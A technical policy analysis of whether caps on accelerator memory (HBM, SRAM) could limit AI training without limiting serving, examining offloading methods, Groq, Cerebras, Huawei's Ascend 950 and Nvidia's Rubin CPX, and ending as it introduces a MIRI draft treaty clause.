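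A larger limitation is that Yuan and colleagues checked quality only in fine-tuning, using mathematics problems and models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights. MegaTrain matched ordinary training in these tests, with the smaller model answering 89.0% of problems correctly after MegaTrain and 88.9% after ordinary training. But fine-tuning needs far less text than training a model from scratch. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, and an RTX 3090 would need about 1,400 years to train even the 14-billion-weight model on that much text. A person with one chip would therefore run out of computing power long before the lack of HBM mattered.

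### Smaller training states

MegaTrain also saves memory by dropping the full-precision copy of the weights, which cuts the training state from 16 bytes per weight to 12. The 120-billion-weight model then needs 1.44 TB and would not have fitted in the host's memory at 16 bytes per weight. The fine-tuning results suggest that dropping the copy did little harm over a short run, but they do not cover long runs.

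Other methods shrink the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. *Adafactor* (Shazeer and Stern, 2018) replaced the average of the squared gradient with one number for each row and each column of a weight matrix, so an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix needs about 16,000 numbers instead of 67 million. It also showed that training could do without the other average. *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (Dettmers and colleagues, 2021) kept both averages but stored each in one byte per weight. Muon, which DeepSeek used for most of V4, keeps only one average.

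| Method | Bytes per weight | Training state of Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, as in the standard rule | 16 | 1.13 TB |
| Muon | 12 | 0.85 TB |
| Adam without the full-precision copy | 12 | 0.85 TB |
| Adam with 1-byte averages | 10 | 0.71 TB |
| Adafactor without the average of the gradient | about 8 | 0.56 TB |
| Finished model in 16-bit numbers, for comparison | 2 | 0.14 TB |

Smaller number formats save memory in the parts of training where rounding does less harm. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with most of its heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and its optimizer's running averages stored in 16 bits. But most developers still keep one precise copy of each weight, so smaller formats reduce training memory by a smaller proportion than serving memory. A memory cap based on today's ratio between the two could therefore be too strict or too loose within a few years.

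### What it costs to move the optimizer state

Even when a model is very large, each chip in a cluster has to keep moving only a small share of its optimizer state. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights need about 8.1 TB of optimizer state at the usual 12 bytes each. Divided among its 2,048 chips, that is 3.9 GB per chip, or 2.6 GB if the optimizer's averages are stored in 16 bits, as DeepSeek did.

A link of 64 GB a second carries 3.9 GB in 0.06 seconds, or 0.6% of a ten-second training step. The chip must fetch the state and write it back, since the averages change at every step. Together these transfers take 0.06 seconds if the link carries data both ways at once, or 0.12 seconds (1.2% of the step) if they happen one after the other.

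The ten-second step is an assumption, and corresponds to about 32 million tokens at V3's average speed. With a two-second step, moving the state would take 3 to 6% of the step. The host's memory may also be slower than the link. Yuan and colleagues give about 200 GB a second for the host memory of an H200 server, and if eight chips shared that, each would get 25 GB a second. Fetching the state and writing it back would then take 0.31 seconds, or 3% of a ten-second step. DeepSeek could avoid most of this transfer by running the optimizer on the host, as Ren and colleagues did, because only 1.3 GB per chip would cross the link.

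Offloading the optimizer state also saves little memory per chip, because the state is already spread across the cluster. Under the 16 GB cap considered earlier, with one copy of V3 on 2,048 chips, it would raise the memory left for activations from about 4 GB per chip to 6.6 GB, which could affect whether the run was practical. Under an 8 GB cap, DeepSeek would have to offload the working weights and gradients as well, because they would take 9.4 GB per chip.

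### Streaming the weights

Moving the weights takes much longer, and this is where training and serving differ most. Llama 3 70B takes up 141 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so moving its weights over a 64 GB/s link takes 2.2 seconds for each pass through the model. A training batch needs a forward and a backward pass, so the transfers take 4.4 seconds. The gradients can travel to the host during the backward pass, since they move in the opposite direction to the weights.

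The chip can compute with one layer's weights while the next layer's weights load. Training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass, or 424 billion for this model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed, the chip processes 944 tokens a second, or about 4,200 in 4.4 seconds. If the batch is at least that large, the link no longer limits the speed. Recomputing activations adds a third pass over the weights and raises the total to 8 operations per weight, so the batch must then be at least about 4,700 tokens.

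Meta's training passages were 8,192 tokens long, so one passage is enough, and it would fit on a small chip. The inputs to all 80 layers take 10.7 GB, two layers of weights take 3.5 GB, one layer of gradients takes 1.8 GB, and one layer's activations take about 2.3 GB, which adds up to roughly 18 GB. A chip with 24 GB of memory could in principle train the model at close to the speed of one with 141 GB, as long as its host had room for the 1.13 TB of training state.

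In decode, each new token requires another pass over the weights, so a user waits 2.2 seconds per token regardless of batch size. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 37 minutes.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Time to read 141 GB | Batch that hides the delay in training | Fastest decode for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash disk | 10 GB/s | 14 seconds | 27,000 tokens | 0.07 tokens a second |
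| Host memory, ordinary link | 64 GB/s | 2.2 seconds | 4,200 tokens | 0.45 tokens a second |
| Host memory, GH200 link | 450 GB/s | 0.31 seconds | 590 tokens | 3.2 tokens a second |
| HBM of an H200 | 4,800 GB/s | 0.03 seconds | 56 tokens | 34 tokens a second |

A larger batch would produce more tokens in total, but a chip with capped memory has no room for one. A 24 GB chip holding two layers of weights can fit about seven KV caches of 8,000 tokens each. It would generate about three tokens a second in total for those seven users, while in training it could process more than 900 tokens a second. Prefill is closer to training, since a prompt of about 6,300 tokens would keep the chip busy throughout the 2.2-second delay.

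A company serving customers would instead spread the weights over at least six 24 GB chips, and more to leave room for caches. A developer with enough ordinary memory can train with nearly all the training state outside the accelerator, but a company serving the same model at a useful speed has to buy enough fast memory to hold the whole model. Reinforcement learning falls between the two, because the model generates its attempts by decoding, as in serving.

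Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap between training and serving. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but each token uses only 37 billion, so the chip does much less arithmetic for every byte of weights it fetches. Fetching all 1.34 TB of weights twice would take 42 seconds, and a single chip would need a batch of about 76,000 tokens to stay busy for that long, 18 times as many as for Llama 3 70B. The inputs to V3's 61 layers would then take about 66 GB, too much for a 24 GB chip unless it offloaded those too. In decode, a user's token needs only the active experts, which is why KTransformers can run V3 with one consumer GPU.

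Batch size is also limited, because the batches on all the chips in a cluster add up to the total for each step, and beyond some point larger totals stop improving the model in proportion to the extra computing. This would not be a problem for Llama 3 70B on 2,048 chips, where 4,200 tokens per chip makes 8.6 million tokens a step, about a quarter of the total assumed for V3. It could be a problem on tens of thousands of chips, but a developer with that many could spread the weights across their memory instead of streaming them.

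No one has tested offloading at that scale. The largest of these experiments used 512 chips, and the newer ones used between one and 16. Large developers with enough HBM have had little reason to try. If a cap made them try, communication between chips could be a bigger obstacle than the link to the host, as it was at first when the Shenzhen institute trained DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How small a cap would have to be

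These methods all depend on large, fast memory outside the accelerator's package, which none of the experiments restricted. A rule that capped only HBM would still allow them. A stricter rule could also limit host memory or the link to it, but ordinary servers use the same kind of memory for databases and other software, so the rule would affect much more than AI.

Even if host memory is unrestricted, the accelerator needs some working memory. In ZeRO-Infinity, it must hold at least the largest weight matrix with its gradient, and the activations of one layer. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that this takes 3.6 GB per chip for a model with 100 billion weights and 13.3 GB for one with a trillion, at a sequence length of 1,024 tokens. Splitting a large matrix into tiles and processing them one at a time could reduce this further. A cap of 8 GB would therefore not rule out training a very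 large model, though it would force smaller batches and more data traffic.

How much more traffic depends on a result in computer science. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, studied a processor with a small fast memory and an unlimited slow one. They proved that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices with room for *S* numbers in fast memory requires moving at least a constant multiple of

*n*³ / √*S*

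numbers between the two, however the program orders its work. The bound applies when the matrices are too large for the fast memory. Halving the memory then raises the minimum traffic by about 41%, and dividing it by 100 raises it tenfold.

A simple method comes close to the bound. The chip keeps a square block of the answer in fast memory, √*S* numbers on each side. It reads √*S* numbers from each of the two matrices, which let it do one multiplication and one addition for every number in the block. It therefore does √*S* operations per number read, or √*S*/2 per byte with 16-bit numbers.

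A chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second over a 64 GB/s link must do 6,250 operations for each byte, so √*S* has to be 12,500, which takes 156 million numbers, or about 0.3 GB. With less memory than that, the link is too slow for the matrix arithmetic, and each further fourfold cut in memory halves the speed. A cap measured in gigabytes would be far too high to slow training in this way, though the activations could still cause problems.

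The memory a chip needs falls with the square of its link speed. At the GH200's 450 GB a second in each direction, it needs only about 6 MB, less than the tens of megabytes that large accelerators have on the processor. A regulator who wanted a very small memory cap to stop training would therefore have to limit the links too.

The square-root saving does not apply to decode for a single user, which multiplies each weight matrix by one token's numbers. The chip uses each weight only once per token, so reordering the work gains nothing. It must read the whole matrix from wherever it is stored, and a small fast memory on each chip speeds this up only if the company has enough chips to hold all the weights in fast memory.

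## Groq and Cerebras: accelerators without high-bandwidth memory

The American chip designers Groq and Cerebras make accelerators without HBM, so their products are the nearest real examples of an HBM cap of zero. The accelerators instead use SRAM, a very fast memory on the processor itself. Groq's hardware serves trained models, while Cerebras's hardware can both train and serve them.

SRAM takes up far more area per gigabyte than HBM. Cerebras' current main product, the WSE-3, is a single 46,225-square-millimetre chip made from a whole silicon wafer. About half of that area is SRAM, according to SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, and it holds only 44 GB. Two small HBM3E stacks hold 48 GB in about 242 square millimetres.

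The WSE-3 figures below come from Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. The figures for the Groq 3, the generation on sale in 2026, come from a technical post by Nvidia, which now sells the chip.

| Accelerator | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Time to read the whole memory once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, with HBM | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 milliseconds |
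| Groq's first chip | about 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 milliseconds |

### How Groq chips serve a model

A Groq chip can hold only a small piece of a large model, so the software spreads the model over many chips. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* compares this to an assembly line. Each group of chips permanently stores the weights for one stage of the model, and only the activations travel between groups. The compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the chips, schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, so chips rarely wait for data.

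Suppose Llama 3 70B, stored at 1 byte per weight, runs on Groq 3 chips, with each chip reading its share of the weights after the previous chip has finished. Reading all 71 GB then takes about 0.47 milliseconds per token, which limits one user to about 2,100 tokens a second, compared with 48 on an H100. While one chip works on that user's token, the others can work on other users' tokens.

A measured speed is of the same order of magnitude. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* shows an Artificial Analysis chart in which Groq 3 chips generate 3,401 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, and a 100,000-token context. That is about four times as fast as the nearest competitor.

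This speed requires a very large number of chips. The next table gives the minimum number needed to hold each model's weights at 1 byte per weight, with no memory left for conversations.

| Model | Weights | H100 | Groq's first chip | Groq 3 | WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 GB | 1 | about 310 | 142 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 9 | about 2,900 | 1,342 | 16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 GB | 35 | about 12,200 | 5,600 | 64 |

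Nvidia sells the Groq 3 in racks of 256 chips, called LPX. Each rack has 128 GB of SRAM, so Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 22 racks to hold its weights. KV caches take more memory on top of that. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for one 128,000-token conversation would fill 84 chips.

Nvidia pairs LPX racks with racks of Vera Rubin GPUs, its 2026 generation, which do have HBM. The GPUs handle prefill, store the KV caches and do the attention calculations during decode. The Groq chips do the rest of each layer, mainly the experts, and the two kinds of chip exchange activations for every token. Alternatively, the Groq chips can run a small model that guesses several tokens ahead, and the GPUs check the guesses with the large model, so the service depends on HBM in both arrangements.

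### Groq's relationship with Nvidia

On 24 December 2025, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for serving. Groq describes the licence as non-exclusive. It did not disclose the financial terms, but w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq's tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) puts the deal at $20 billion. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia with other staff. Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive and kept its cloud service running, though The American Bazaar notes that CNBC had reported the deal as an acquisition.

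The LPX rack is the main product of the deal so far. ServeTheHome describes it as an optional addition to Vera Rubin systems for customers who will pay more for very fast answers.

### How Cerebras trains with 44 GB

Cerebras uses weight streaming to train models much larger than its wafer's memory. An external store called MemoryX holds all the weights and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. *Weight Streaming Execution*, part of Cerebras' training documentation, explains that only one layer's weights have to fit on the wafer.

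The layers pass through the wafer much as they do through the GPU in MegaTrain, while the activations stay on the wafer. In the backward pass, the wafer computes each layer's gradients and streams them to the store, which updates the weights. The optimizer state therefore never occupies the wafer's memory.

Michael James (2021), a co-founder of Cerebras, wrote that the previous wafer could hold up to 20 billion activations, which would take 40 GB at 2 bytes each. Complete layers of activations fit on the wafer, so the software doesn't have to split large matrix multiplications into blocks.

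The link to the store is slow compared with the SRAM. Lockwood's notes on a cluster of the previous generation put it at 1.2 terabits a second, or about 150 GB a second, for each wafer. At 2 bytes per weight, Llama 3 70B would take nearly a second to load. A large training batch can make this delay unimportant, but a user served this way would get only about one token a second. A company that wants quick answers therefore has to keep all the weights in SRAM, which takes at least four wafers for this model.

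The external store limits model size. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* lists versions with 1.5 TB, 12 TB and 1.2 petabytes. At 16 bytes per weight, the 12 TB version could hold the training state of a model with 750 billion weights, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 has.

### What Cerebras has trained and what it sells

Cerebras has advertised support for models of up to 24 trillion weights on its current system and 120 trillion on its previous one. These figures describe how much the external store can hold, not the sizes of models anyone has trained.

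Two early Cerebras training runs are well documented, and both were much smaller than those for frontier models. In 2023 Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with between 111 million and 13 billion weights, trained on 16 systems of the previous generation. In the same year it worked with G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and the city's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence to train Jais, an Arabic and English model with 13 billion weights. The largest Cerebras-GPT model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so it took roughly 2 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the computing used for DeepSeek-V3. These runs show that chips without HBM can complete a training run, but they are weak evidence about frontier models. The prospectus says that Cerebras and its partners have trained "some of the largest models in the industry".

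The company's growth now comes mainly from serving. Its 2025 revenue was $510 million, with 62% coming from the university in Abu Dhabi and 24% from G42. Both use its systems for training as well as serving. That December, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity for serving, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. Cerebras (2026) reported in August that its cloud revenue had nearly quadrupled in a year, and that it was a launch partner for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

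In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras earned $141.9 million of its $210.8 million revenue from cloud and other services, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026), and its hardware sales fell by 29%. Cerebras attributed its growth to demand for fast serving. Revenue only roughly indicates how much customers train or serve models, because Cerebras's cloud also rents out systems for training, and buyers can switch their machines between training and serving with simple commands.

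Cerebras plans to split serving between two kinds of chip, as Nvidia does. It has signed a preliminary agreement with Amazon Web Services to connect its systems to Amazon's Trainium3 accelerators. In the general approach described in the prospectus, other chips handle prefill and the wafer handles decode.

### Why Cerebras trains and Groq does not

Memory capacity alone is not a sufficient explanation, although a WSE-3 has 88 times as much memory as a Groq 3. The training state of Llama 3 70B would fill about 2,260 Groq 3 chips, or nine racks, not counting activations. DeepSeek-V3's state would fill 84 racks, which have more than six times the rated 8-bit computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used. Training entirely in Groq's SRAM would therefore require buying many more processors than the run needs for computation, which is expensive but possible.

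Groq hardware might also be able to stream weights. Each LPX rack has 12 TB of DDR5 in addition to its SRAM, enough for the training state of DeepSeek-V3. One layer of Llama 3 70B takes 1.8 GB at 2 bytes per weight, which would fit on four chips. Streaming would work well only if the connection to the DDR5 were fast enough to keep the chips busy, and the design would need testing.

Number formats are probably a smaller obstacle to training. Nvidia gives the Groq 3's computing power only for 8-bit arithmetic, which is usually too coarse for accumulating gradients and updating weights. But DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for training its V3 model in 8 bits, and an ordinary processor in the host computer could update the weights.

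Software matters more. Training repeats the same step, so it should suit a compiler that plans everything in advance. But someone would have to write and test the backward pass, the optimizer and failure recovery across thousands of chips. Cerebras did this work years ago. It delivered its first systems in 2020, long before the surge in demand for serving, and its compiler handles both training and serving.

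The business reasons seem at least as strong. Groq built its business on fast serving, and Nvidia licensed the technology for that purpose. Nvidia describes Vera Rubin as the general-purpose system for training and serving, and LPX as a faster way to generate tokens. It already sells GPUs that train well, so it would gain little by making LPX compete with them.

### A rule that counted only HBM

A cap on HBM capacity, even a cap of zero, would not apply to Groq's or Cerebras's chips. Cerebras would lose the least, since its hardware could still both train and serve models. Groq 3 chips could still serve models by themselves, but Nvidia's system combining them with GPUs would perform worse, because the GPUs that store the caches would have less memory. Long conversations would then require many more GPUs or fill the Groq chips' SRAM.

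The existing US rules have a similar gap. The WSE-3 has a memory bandwidth of about 450 GB a second per square millimetre of wafer, far above the December 2024 threshold of 2, but 3A090.c covers stacked memory and not SRAM inside a processor. Limits on computing power fill much of this gap. The Groq 3 has a TPP of nearly 10,000 based on Nvidia's 8-bit figure, about twice the level at which a data-centre chip needs a licence, and the WSE-3 is far above that level. Cerebras says in its prospectus that it needs a licence or a licence exception to export its products.

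The gap could matter under the January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, which counts a chip's bandwidth to DRAM but not to SRAM. The Groq 3 appears to fall under the policy's limits on both TPP and DRAM bandwidth, so an exporter could ask for case-by-case review of it, even though it has 45 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

Few buyers could replace HBM with SRAM quickly. Each WSE-3 uses a whole wafer from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced processors. A strict cap on HBM would still make SRAM-based chips more attractive, especially to developers that can afford to buy them for training.

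### A rule that counted all fast memory

A regulator could cover accelerators without HBM by counting SRAM and HBM together. A limit of 24 GB per chip would easily allow the Groq 3 but not the WSE-3, so it would seem to permit serving while restricting training.

That result would depend on how Cerebras cuts its silicon. SemiAnalysis describes the wafer as a grid of 84 identical sections, so each holds 0.52 GB, almost exactly the capacity of a Groq 3. Cerebras could comply by cutting each wafer in half, which would leave 22 GB per chip. By the earlier estimate, streaming Llama 3 70B through a chip with one training passage takes roughly 18 GB, so each half could still train the model. Together, the halves could also store as many weights for serving as the whole wafer, but decode would have to send more of its messages over slower links while a user waits for the output.

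A limit on the total fast memory in a cluster would avoid this problem, but a limit low enough to block training would be nearly low enough to block serving. Tom's Hardware puts a WSE-3's theoretical computing power at about 62 H100s, so about 33 wafers would match the 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3. Those wafers would have 1.45 TB of SRAM in total, less than 1% of the HBM in DeepSeek's cluster. Nobody is known to have trained so large a model on so few wafers, and the number needed would probably be higher. To block a run on 33 wafers, a regulator would have to set the limit below 1.45 TB, but serving the finished model from SRAM takes 0.67 TB for the weights, plus space for caches.

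## Huawei's Ascend 950 and Nvidia's Rubin CPX: memory chosen by task

Huawei and Nvidia have each planned pairs of accelerators that work side by side, with different memory on each. These choices are useful evidence about memory limits because a company that pays for the memory has a strong reason to find out which tasks need it. Both companies separated prefill from decode rather than training from serving, and Huawei grouped training with decode.

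### Why prefill and decode suit different chips

When one chip handles both phases of serving, a long prompt that arrives while the chip is writing answers either delays those answers or has to wait. A company can avoid this by running the two phases on separate groups of chips, as DeepSeek does with its H800s. Nvidia claims that doing so raised output per GPU by nearly 1.5 times on machines of the B200's generation, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results*.

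Using the same chip for both groups still wastes memory. In an example from *Another Giant Leap*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025), prompts longer than about 32,000 tokens use all of the system's computing power, while the share of memory bandwidth in use falls. HBM has become the most expensive part of Nvidia's accelerator packages, so a prefill chip with less of it, or with slower memory, saves a lot of money.

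Splitting the work means the prefill chip must send the finished KV cache to the decode chip. In the rack Nvidia planned for the Rubin CPX, each CPX had its own network card running at 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second. At that speed, Llama 3 70B's 42 GB cache for a 128,000-token prompt would take 0.4 seconds to send, and DeepSeek-V3's compressed 9 GB cache would take 0.09 seconds. The CPX would need at least two seconds to process the same prompt with Llama, and it could send each layer's cache as soon as it was ready, so the transfer would add little delay.

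### The two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei announced the Ascend 950 in September 2025. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote speech at the company's annual conference, describes two versions with the same processor die, rated at one petaflop (a million billion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic and two petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic. The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT is for decode and training. Huawei designed a different type of HBM for each.

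Xu said Huawei grouped prefill with recommendation because both need a lot of computing power but less memory bandwidth, and both can keep some of their data outside the chip's own memory. The 950PR therefore uses HiBL 1.0, which Xu described as cheaper than HBM3E. Xu said decode and training both need high memory bandwidth and fast links between chips, so the 950DT uses the faster HiZQ 2.0.

The 950PR's announced memory figures come from the research organisation Epoch AI. The chip Huawei launched has somewhat less memory, 112 GB according to the market-research firm TrendForce. TrendForce also gives a bandwidth of 1.4 TB a second for the Atlas 350, a card that carries the chip. The last row of the table gives the decode ceiling, calculated as in the H20 comparison, for a model with 70 billion weights stored at 1 byte each.

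| | 950PR, as announced | 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Prefill, recommendation | Prefill, recommendation | Decode, training |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 112 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 1.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Maximum decode speed for one user | 23 tokens a second | 20 tokens a second | 57 tokens a second |

As announced, the 950DT has only an eighth more capacity than the 950PR but two and a half times the bandwidth. A capacity cap of 130 GB would allow the 950PR and forbid the 950DT, but Huawei could avoid it by using slightly smaller stacks at the same speed. A bandwidth limit of 2 TB a second would be harder to avoid. Chinese buyers would keep the 950PR for prefill and recommendation but lose the 950DT for decode and training, so the limit would restrict half of serving as well as training.

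The 950PR has 3.4 times the computing power of Nvidia's H20 and slightly more memory capacity, but only about a third of its memory bandwidth.

### What Huawei had shipped by late 2026

Huawei scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026 and the 950DT for the fourth. In September 2026 it set 30 September as the date it would start renting out clusters of Ascend 950 chips through its cloud service in China, and 30 November as the date abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The cluster cost about $150 million and is for foreign customers.

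The largest known plan for the 950DT is for serving. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that DeepSeek intends to put at least 160,000 of them in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Their combined 8-bit speed would be about 40 times that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. The article also says that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips for training. If that changes, DeepSeek could train on these chips without altering their memory, because Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and serving.

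Huawei is keeping separate chips for prefill and for decode and training in its next generation. The decode and training chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026). The prefill chip is due two quarters later.

### Nvidia's Rubin CPX

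Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX in September 2025 as a companion to Rubin, its main GPU for 2026. The CPX was designed for prefill on very long inputs, such as a large software project or an hour of video, which can take up to a million tokens. Instead of HBM, it had 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards. NVIDIA (2025) rated it at 30 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and expected to sell it from the end of 2026.

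Patel and colleagues put the CPX's speed at 20 petaflops when it cannot skip zeros, 60% of the Rubin GPU's speed. The CPX's memory bandwidth was about 2 TB a second, a tenth of Rubin's 20.5 TB. It also lacked NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, and communicated through ordinary network cards. Its memory would cost about a fifth as much as Rubin's, and it would not need the advanced packaging that HBM requires. Nvidia planned a rack with 144 CPXs and 72 Rubin GPUs, and a separate CPX rack for customers who wanted to choose their own ratio of CPXs to GPUs.

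That version never went on sale. Nvidia left the CPX out of the product plans it presented at its annual conference in March 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*, 2026). Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, told reporters "we've pulled CPX" so that the company could concentrate on decode with Groq's chips (Tom's Hardware, *GTC 2026*, 2026). He still called the CPX a good idea and suggested it for the next generation. Rubin GPUs took over prefill, and the Groq 3 chips entered full production in August (Hsiao, *Nvidia Groq 3 LPX enters full production for faster agentic AI inference*, 2026).

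Electronics industry analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported on 1 September that Nvidia had revived the CPX with a very different design. According to 李 in *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, the new version has 168 GB of HBM4 instead of GDDR7, nearly as much computing power as the standard Rubin GPU, and NVLink connections of 1 to 1.5 TB a second among the eight chips in a tray. Production would start in the first quarter of 2027. Schilling, in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7*, gives 288 GB for the same chip, but 168 GB is more likely to be right because it matches the 1.34 TB that Kuo reports for a tray of eight. These details come from an analyst, not from an Nvidia announcement.

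### Could the prefill chips train a large model?

DeepSeek-V3's training run gives a way to estimate whether they could. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, so the table shows how many prefill chips would match the 8-bit speed of its 2,048 H800s. The 950PR row uses the memory of the Atlas 350 card and assumes the computing power Huawei announced. Nvidia gave the CPX's speed only for 4-bit numbers, so the table assumes its 8-bit speed would be half that.

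The traffic column shows how much data each chip would send to pass tokens to their experts. This is about 11 MB per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass should add about the same amount.

| Chip | 8-bit petaflops | Chips needed | Combined memory | Memory bandwidth per petaflop | Expert traffic per chip | Speed of the chip's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 1.98 | 2,048 | 164 TB | 1.7 TB/s | 34 GB/s | 160 GB/s within a server, 40 GB/s between servers |
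| Ascend 950PR | 1 | 4,050 | 454 TB | 1.4 TB/s | 17 GB/s | up to 2,000 GB/s |
| Rubin CPX, 2025 design | 10 | 405 | 52 TB | 0.2 TB/s | 170 GB/s | 100 GB/s |

The 950PR looks capable of training a model like V3. It has four-fifths as much memory bandwidth per petaflop as the H800, which V3 was trained on, and the cluster would have nearly three times as much memory. Its links are also much faster. Xu gave a speed of 2 TB a second for both versions. This is a peak figure that may count both directions, and a plug-in card might not offer all of it, but the chip would need less than 1% of it for expert traffic. The main drawback is that DeepSeek would have needed twice as many chips.

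Software would be a smaller obstacle for the 950PR than for most new chips. The Shenzhen institute that did further training on DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the older Ascend 910C. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, the 950 series has an all-new instruction set, so existing programs will need changes. But Huawei has to make those changes anyway to sell the 950DT for training, and most of that work should carry over to the 950PR because the two versions share a die.

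The 2025 CPX design would have been a much worse choice. Its links could not carry the expert traffic at full speed, and a developer would have needed about 700 chips to spread that traffic out, even if nothing else slowed them down. The 405 chips in the table would also have had about 25 GB of memory for each H800 they replaced. That is close to the 24 GB cap considered for DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek would have had to recompute activations. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia probably reduced the parts of the chip that handle high-precision numbers, which training needs for its gradients and updates.

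Memory bandwidth is less certain to be a problem. Training Llama 3 70B takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per 8,192-token passage. The chip moves about 0.8 TB per passage if it reads the weights twice, writes the gradients once, and writes and reads the activations once each. At 40% of rated speed, a 950PR would need 0.09 TB a second, or 7% of its bandwidth, and a CPX would need 0.9 TB a second, nearly half. Real programs read much of the data more than once, so the CPX could easily run short of bandwidth, but the 950PR has plenty to spare.

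Reinforcement learning would suffer more on either chip because of its decode work, unless the developer had other chips for that part.

The redesigned CPX that Kuo describes would remove most of these obstacles. Its eight-chip tray would hold the 1.13 TB training state of Llama 3 70B, with about 0.2 TB left for activations, and fast links would connect the chips in a tray. The chip would probably train well, although it is still intended for prefill.

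### How much a chip's intended use tells a regulator

A manufacturer's description of a chip's purpose tells buyers where the chip gives the best value, but a determined buyer can use it for other work. The 950PR and 950DT can run the same programs because they have the same processor. Buck said of the Groq chips and GPUs that share decode that "both processors can do both things". Until recently, companies trained models and ran both phases of serving on the same GPUs, and most accepted the waste. By this argument, Huawei's grouping of training with decode reflects prices, and a buyer with only 950PRs might still be able to train.

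The argument is correct, and the estimates above support it. But a memory limit would also work mainly by raising costs, so it matters which task slow memory makes more expensive. The 950PR has the same computing power as the 950DT but about a third of its bandwidth. Decode for one user would run at about a third of the 950DT's speed, and sharing the chip among many users would recover only some of that loss. Training would probably lose less, since its speed depends mostly on the processor. A buyer who could get only chips like the 950PR would therefore have more trouble serving models than training them.

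Huawei's engineers know their chips in more detail than these estimates capture, and they may have measured a larger performance loss in training than the calculation suggests, but Xu did not publish any measurements. He may also have been thinking of the links between chips, which he listed with memory bandwidth as something both decode and training need. Both versions have the same links, though, so that would not explain why training needs the faster memory.

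Nvidia's response to the HBM shortage also suggests that it values memory speed over capacity. It is reportedly testing versions of Rubin Ultra, the model after Rubin, with 192 or 256 GB of HBM, although it had shown a version with 1 TB (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*). Part of the reduction may come from using fewer processor dies per package. One customer said that memory per GPU was not a top concern. TrendForce expects any cut to come from using fewer layers in each stack, which reduces capacity but not speed, because Nvidia's main aim for this generation is faster memory (聯合新聞網's *集邦：2027年DRAM供給持續緊張 輝達評估下調Rubin Ultra HBM配置*). A capacity cap would push manufacturers in a direction some are already considering for commercial reasons, and the resulting GPUs would still be fast enough to train on.

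## A draft treaty clause on memory bandwidth, and how a capacity cap could be checked

Export rules affect which chips a buyer can get. A treaty could also restrict how operators use the chips they already have, and one draft treaty lists memory as a way to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs but let people keep using existing models. A capacity cap is also meant to restrict training without stopping that use.

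### The clause on memory bandwidth

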